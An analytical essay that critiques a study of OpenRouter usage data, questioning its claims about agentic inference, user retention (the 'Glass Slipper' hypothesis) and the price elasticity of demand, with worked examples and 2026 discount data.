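OpenRouter's records don't directly show whether a request was one step in a longer task, why a customer kept using a model, or how much the customer would have used at a different price. Aubakirova and colleagues inferred the answers from recorded data such as prompt lengths and the months each account was active. These measurements don't fully support their conclusions that agentic inference had become the normal way to use models, that users stay with the first model to solve a hard problem for them, and that price has little effect on use.

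### Agents

An agent works in a loop. An application sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model responds with a call to one of them. The application runs the tool and sends back the result, usually with everything that came before, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. One instruction from a person can produce dozens of requests. The study treats each request separately, so it can't count these loops and relies on indirect signs of them.

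One sign is the use of reasoning models, which went from a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Lambert objected that reasoning models use far more tokens per request than other models, so they can process most of the tokens without handling most of the requests. Suppose that 20 of every 100 requests go to reasoning models, with prompts of 16,000 tokens and completions of 1,000, and the other 80 go to ordinary models, with prompts of 3,500 tokens and completions of 250. Reasoning models then process 340,000 of the 640,000 tokens, or 53%, while handling a fifth of the requests. The average request in this example has 6,000 prompt tokens and 400 completion tokens, close to the study's figures for late 2025.

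Long prompts account for almost all of the effect in this example. If the reasoning models had also written only 250 tokens per request, their share would have fallen one point, to 52%. Completions, including hidden reasoning, are about 6% of total tokens, so hidden reasoning can't explain much of the rise. Lambert's conclusion holds if customers send their longest prompts to reasoning models. They probably do, because programming has the longest prompts and several of the most used reasoning models are popular for coding.

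"State of AI" also doesn't make clear which models it counts as reasoning models. Its five most used are xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. No Claude model is among them, although Anthropic led in programming and Aubakirova and colleagues name Claude 4.5 as one of the releases behind the growth in reasoning use. Customers can switch Claude's reasoning on or off, and the study doesn't explain how it treated models with that option. Aubakirova and colleagues also take the growth partly as a sign that users prefer models suited to agents. But most leading new models in 2025 were reasoning models, so a customer who just wanted the latest version would usually have got one.

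Tool calls are a more direct sign of agents. The study measures the share of tokens in requests that ended because the model called a tool. "State of AI" describes a consistent rise in this share through 2025 but gives no percentages in the text. The chart has a spike in May, which the website version attributes largely to "one sizable account". The arXiv version omits this explanation, so its readers can't tell that one account could move the figure for the whole platform.

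In early 2025, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models accounted for most of the tokens in requests with tools. Other models joined them by the middle of the year, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained quickly from the end of September. The caption on the chart of these models refers to tools *provided* to a model, whether or not the model used them, but "State of AI" says it does not report that measure because OpenRouter introduced it only in September.

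Even a correct count of tool calls wouldn't show how many steps a task took, because a request from a chatbot that looks up the weather once ends the same way as a request from a coding agent on its fortieth step.

Requests also became much longer. Average prompts grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, and average completions from about 150 to 400. Programming caused most of the growth in prompts, while other categories stayed fairly flat. The study also puts the average length of a request, prompt and completion together, at just over 5,400 tokens in late 2025. That is less than the average for prompts alone, so the two averages must cover different weeks or different sets of requests, but the study doesn't mention the discrepancy.

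Aubakirova and colleagues conclude from these trends that the *median* request is now "part of a structured, agent-like loop". The median is the middle request when all are ranked by length or complexity, but the study reports only averages, which a minority of very long requests can raise. In the example above, the average request has 6,400 tokens and the median has 3,750. The study's other figures suggest that the median request wasn't about programming. If programming accounted for half of all tokens and its requests were three to four times as long as others, it made up only 20 to 25% of requests.

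Agents probably caused much of the growth in tokens, and coding agents have since risen to the top of OpenRouter's app rankings. To find out whether agents also make most of the requests, OpenRouter would have to group requests by task and count the steps in each task.

### User retention

The study measures loyalty by *activity retention*, the percentage of a model's monthly cohort that used the model in a given later month. Someone who skips a month and then returns counts as active again, so the percentage can rise over time.

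Most cohorts shrank quickly, but a few early ones did not. Aubakirova and colleagues propose the "Glass Slipper" hypothesis to explain these exceptions, named after the shoe that fits only Cinderella. It holds that some customers have valuable tasks that no existing model can do well or cheaply enough, and they try each new model on them. When one works, they build their software and habits around it. Switching then takes time and money, so they stay even after better models appear. Customers who don't find a fit keep moving between models.

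| Model | Cohorts |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | About 40% of the May 2025 cohort active in month five; later cohorts much lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 40% of the June 2025 cohort active in month five; later cohorts much lower |
| GPT-4o mini | The July 2024 cohort lasted; all later ones left quickly |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick | No cohort lasted |
| DeepSeek R1 | The April 2025 cohort shrank, then grew around month three |
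| DeepSeek V3-0324 | The July 2025 cohort shrank, then grew around month two |

The loyal cohorts may contain keener users. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini on 18 July 2024, and Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, so all three cohorts consist mostly of people who started within two weeks of a release. People who try a new model that quickly tend to use models a lot, and heavy users are more likely to be active in any later month, whatever problem the model solved for them. Gemini's June cohort probably also included many people who had used the preview versions, available since March, and had already decided to keep using the model.

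"State of AI" argues that a lasting fit can form only while users see a model as being at the frontier. GPT-4o mini is also an awkward example of this because OpenAI launched it as a small, cheap model that was less capable than GPT-4o. Its early users may have stayed because it was good enough for the price.

Newer versions could also make later cohorts look less loyal. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, four months after the May cohort started with Sonnet 4 but only one month after the August cohort did. Even if both cohorts were equally willing to upgrade, the August cohort would have left sooner after joining. The data also ended too early for a full comparison. By 30 November, at most one later Gemini 2.5 Pro cohort could have reached month five, so "State of AI" must be comparing most of the others after fewer months.

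Chance is a less likely explanation for models this popular, but the study gives no cohort sizes, so readers can't rule it out. In a cohort of 50 people, for example, 40% is 20 people, and chance could shift the figure by ten points or more.

Activity also does not show that a customer is locked in. Someone who has moved nearly all their work to Sonnet 4.5 but still runs one old script on Sonnet 4 appears to count as retained. A company that commits to Claude and moves to Anthropic's own API counts as lost, although it is the kind of customer the hypothesis describes.

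"State of AI" calls retention "the true measure of defensibility", but its price data suggest that a model can be heavily used without a loyal launch cohort. The study says that Gemini 2.0 Flash "failed to lock in any user base", but also lists it among the most used models, as a "default high-volume workhorse". Gemini 2.0 Flash processed about 70% as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 4, though it had been available for a few months longer.

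Aubakirova and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's returning users to a "boomerang effect", in which people try alternatives and find that DeepSeek suits them best. The records show only that some accounts became active again. A free offer, or a roleplay app that changed its default model, could have had the same result. The website version credits DeepSeek's "superior combination" of performance, cost and other features, which the arXiv version changes to a "potential combination". The hypothesis is hard to test against charts like these because it can explain almost any pattern of staying, leaving or returning by how well a model suits its users.

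OpenRouter has data that could help separate the explanations. It could compare early and late adopters who had used the platform equally heavily before they tried the model. If the early adopters were still more loyal, keenness alone would not explain the difference. Tracking how many tokens each user spent on the model, instead of just whether they were active, would show whether they still used it for most of their work. Records of which model people used next would show whether they upgraded within the same family or switched to a competitor. The Glass Slipper hypothesis predicts that loyal users would keep a particular task on the old model even when a better one cost the same.

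### Price

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's total tokens against its effective price, what customers actually paid per million tokens. This is often below the list price because providers charge less for *cached* text, which they have recently processed and can reuse. Along the trend line, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. They inferred that demand is "relatively price-inelastic" and that makers of proprietary models can charge high prices for important work. Tunguz repeated the inference, arguing that proprietary providers had kept their pricing power although open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper.

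The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price, usually given without its minus sign. Going by the study's line, it would be 0.05 to 0.07. But elasticity measures how customers respond when a product's price changes, whereas the line compares different models at different prices. Better models generally cost more and attract more use, which hides the effect of price. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, cost 37 times as much per token as Alibaba's Qwen 2 7B Instruct, a small older model, and processed about 8,500 times as many tokens.

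Use can also affect the effective price. Coding agents resend the same text many times, so heavy use by agents increases the share of cached tokens, which cost less, and lowers the average price. Total tokens also depend on how long a model has been available, and the study's chart includes models that had just been released.

A statistical model of demand that allows customers to switch between products gives a much higher elasticity. Estimated from 27 weeks of OpenRouter data, the average is 0.78, although this depends partly on an assumed size for the market outside OpenRouter. In the same model, switching responds about 15 times more strongly to price within the open-weight and proprietary groups than between them. This supports a narrower version of the study's claim, that customers care about price but cheap open-weight models may put only limited pressure on the price of proprietary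 ones.

Discounts on two OpenAI models in the summer of 2026 provided a more direct test, because the prices changed while the models stayed the same. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* covers 27 July to 14 August, when GPT-5.6 Terra and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna were half price on the platform. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna, which brought the total reductions to 60% and 90%. Daily tokens rose 5.6-fold on Terra and 13.8-fold on Luna, but only 11% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a more expensive model that had launched on the same day as the other two and stayed at full price.

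These figures imply a price elasticity of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna, calculated with logarithms because the changes are so large. When elasticity is above 1, a price cut increases total spending, and spending on Terra would have roughly doubled.

The result applies to single models, which can gain customers from their competitors, so it doesn't show how much a general fall in prices would increase use. OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of the two models' gain in token share came from other companies' models. Those models still processed slightly more tokens than before, so the discounts may have created new use as well as diverting existing use.

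About 32% of the customers who had used Terra or Luna during the discounts used them again in the following six days. Daily tokens were 38% higher than during the discounts, which OpenRouter attributed mostly to "a few whales", or very large customers. But OpenAI's cuts to its list prices remained in effect, so customers were still paying much less for Luna than at its launch.

Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that without its list-price cut, Luna would have offered less quality for the cost of a task than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Competition from open-weight models therefore seems to have limited what OpenAI could charge for a small model. This competition may matter less for the most capable models, although Sol received a 50% discount on 17 August and its use jumped immediately.

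OpenRouter published figures for the whole platform in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), paid tokens rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, spending rose 7.6-fold, and the average price per token fell by 83%. The figures exclude free models, resellers and customers who use their own provider accounts. OpenRouter also measured elasticity, where a value of 1 means total spending stays the same as prices fall. It was 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth quarter to 16 November. In the latest four weeks, tokens rose 39% and spending hardly changed, which implies an elasticity of about 1.

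Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, took the same data as a sign that elasticity was falling "ever closer to zero". This confuses elasticity with growth in spending. Spending growth was near zero, but with an elasticity of zero, lower prices would have brought no extra use, and spending would have fallen as fast as prices.

Kedrosky was writing about the *Jevons paradox*, named after William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's total use of coal. In discussions of AI, the term usually means that cheaper tokens lead customers to spend more in total, which requires an elasticity above 1. Aubakirova and colleagues saw "some evidence" of the paradox in cheap, popular models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but did not test for it. The paradox is hard to reconcile with their trend line, because at an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07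 spending would fall almost in proportion to price.

The 2026 figures are not a clean measure of demand either, because an average price can fall without any model getting cheaper. Suppose customers use 10 million tokens on a model that costs $2 per million, then switch to using 5 million on that model and 50 million on another that costs $0.20 per million. They still spend $20, but their token use has risen 5.5-fold and their average price has fallen by 82%. OpenRouter's measure would give an elasticity of 1, although neither model's price has changed. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* describes a similar shift in 2026, with developers moving easy and medium-difficulty work to much cheaper open models.

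The measure also attributes to price any growth that came from new customers, better models or the spread of agents. Using OpenRouter's data, a16z's *Jevons or Bust* examines whether lower prices are driving demand and concludes, "seems like it, but it's a little hard to tell."
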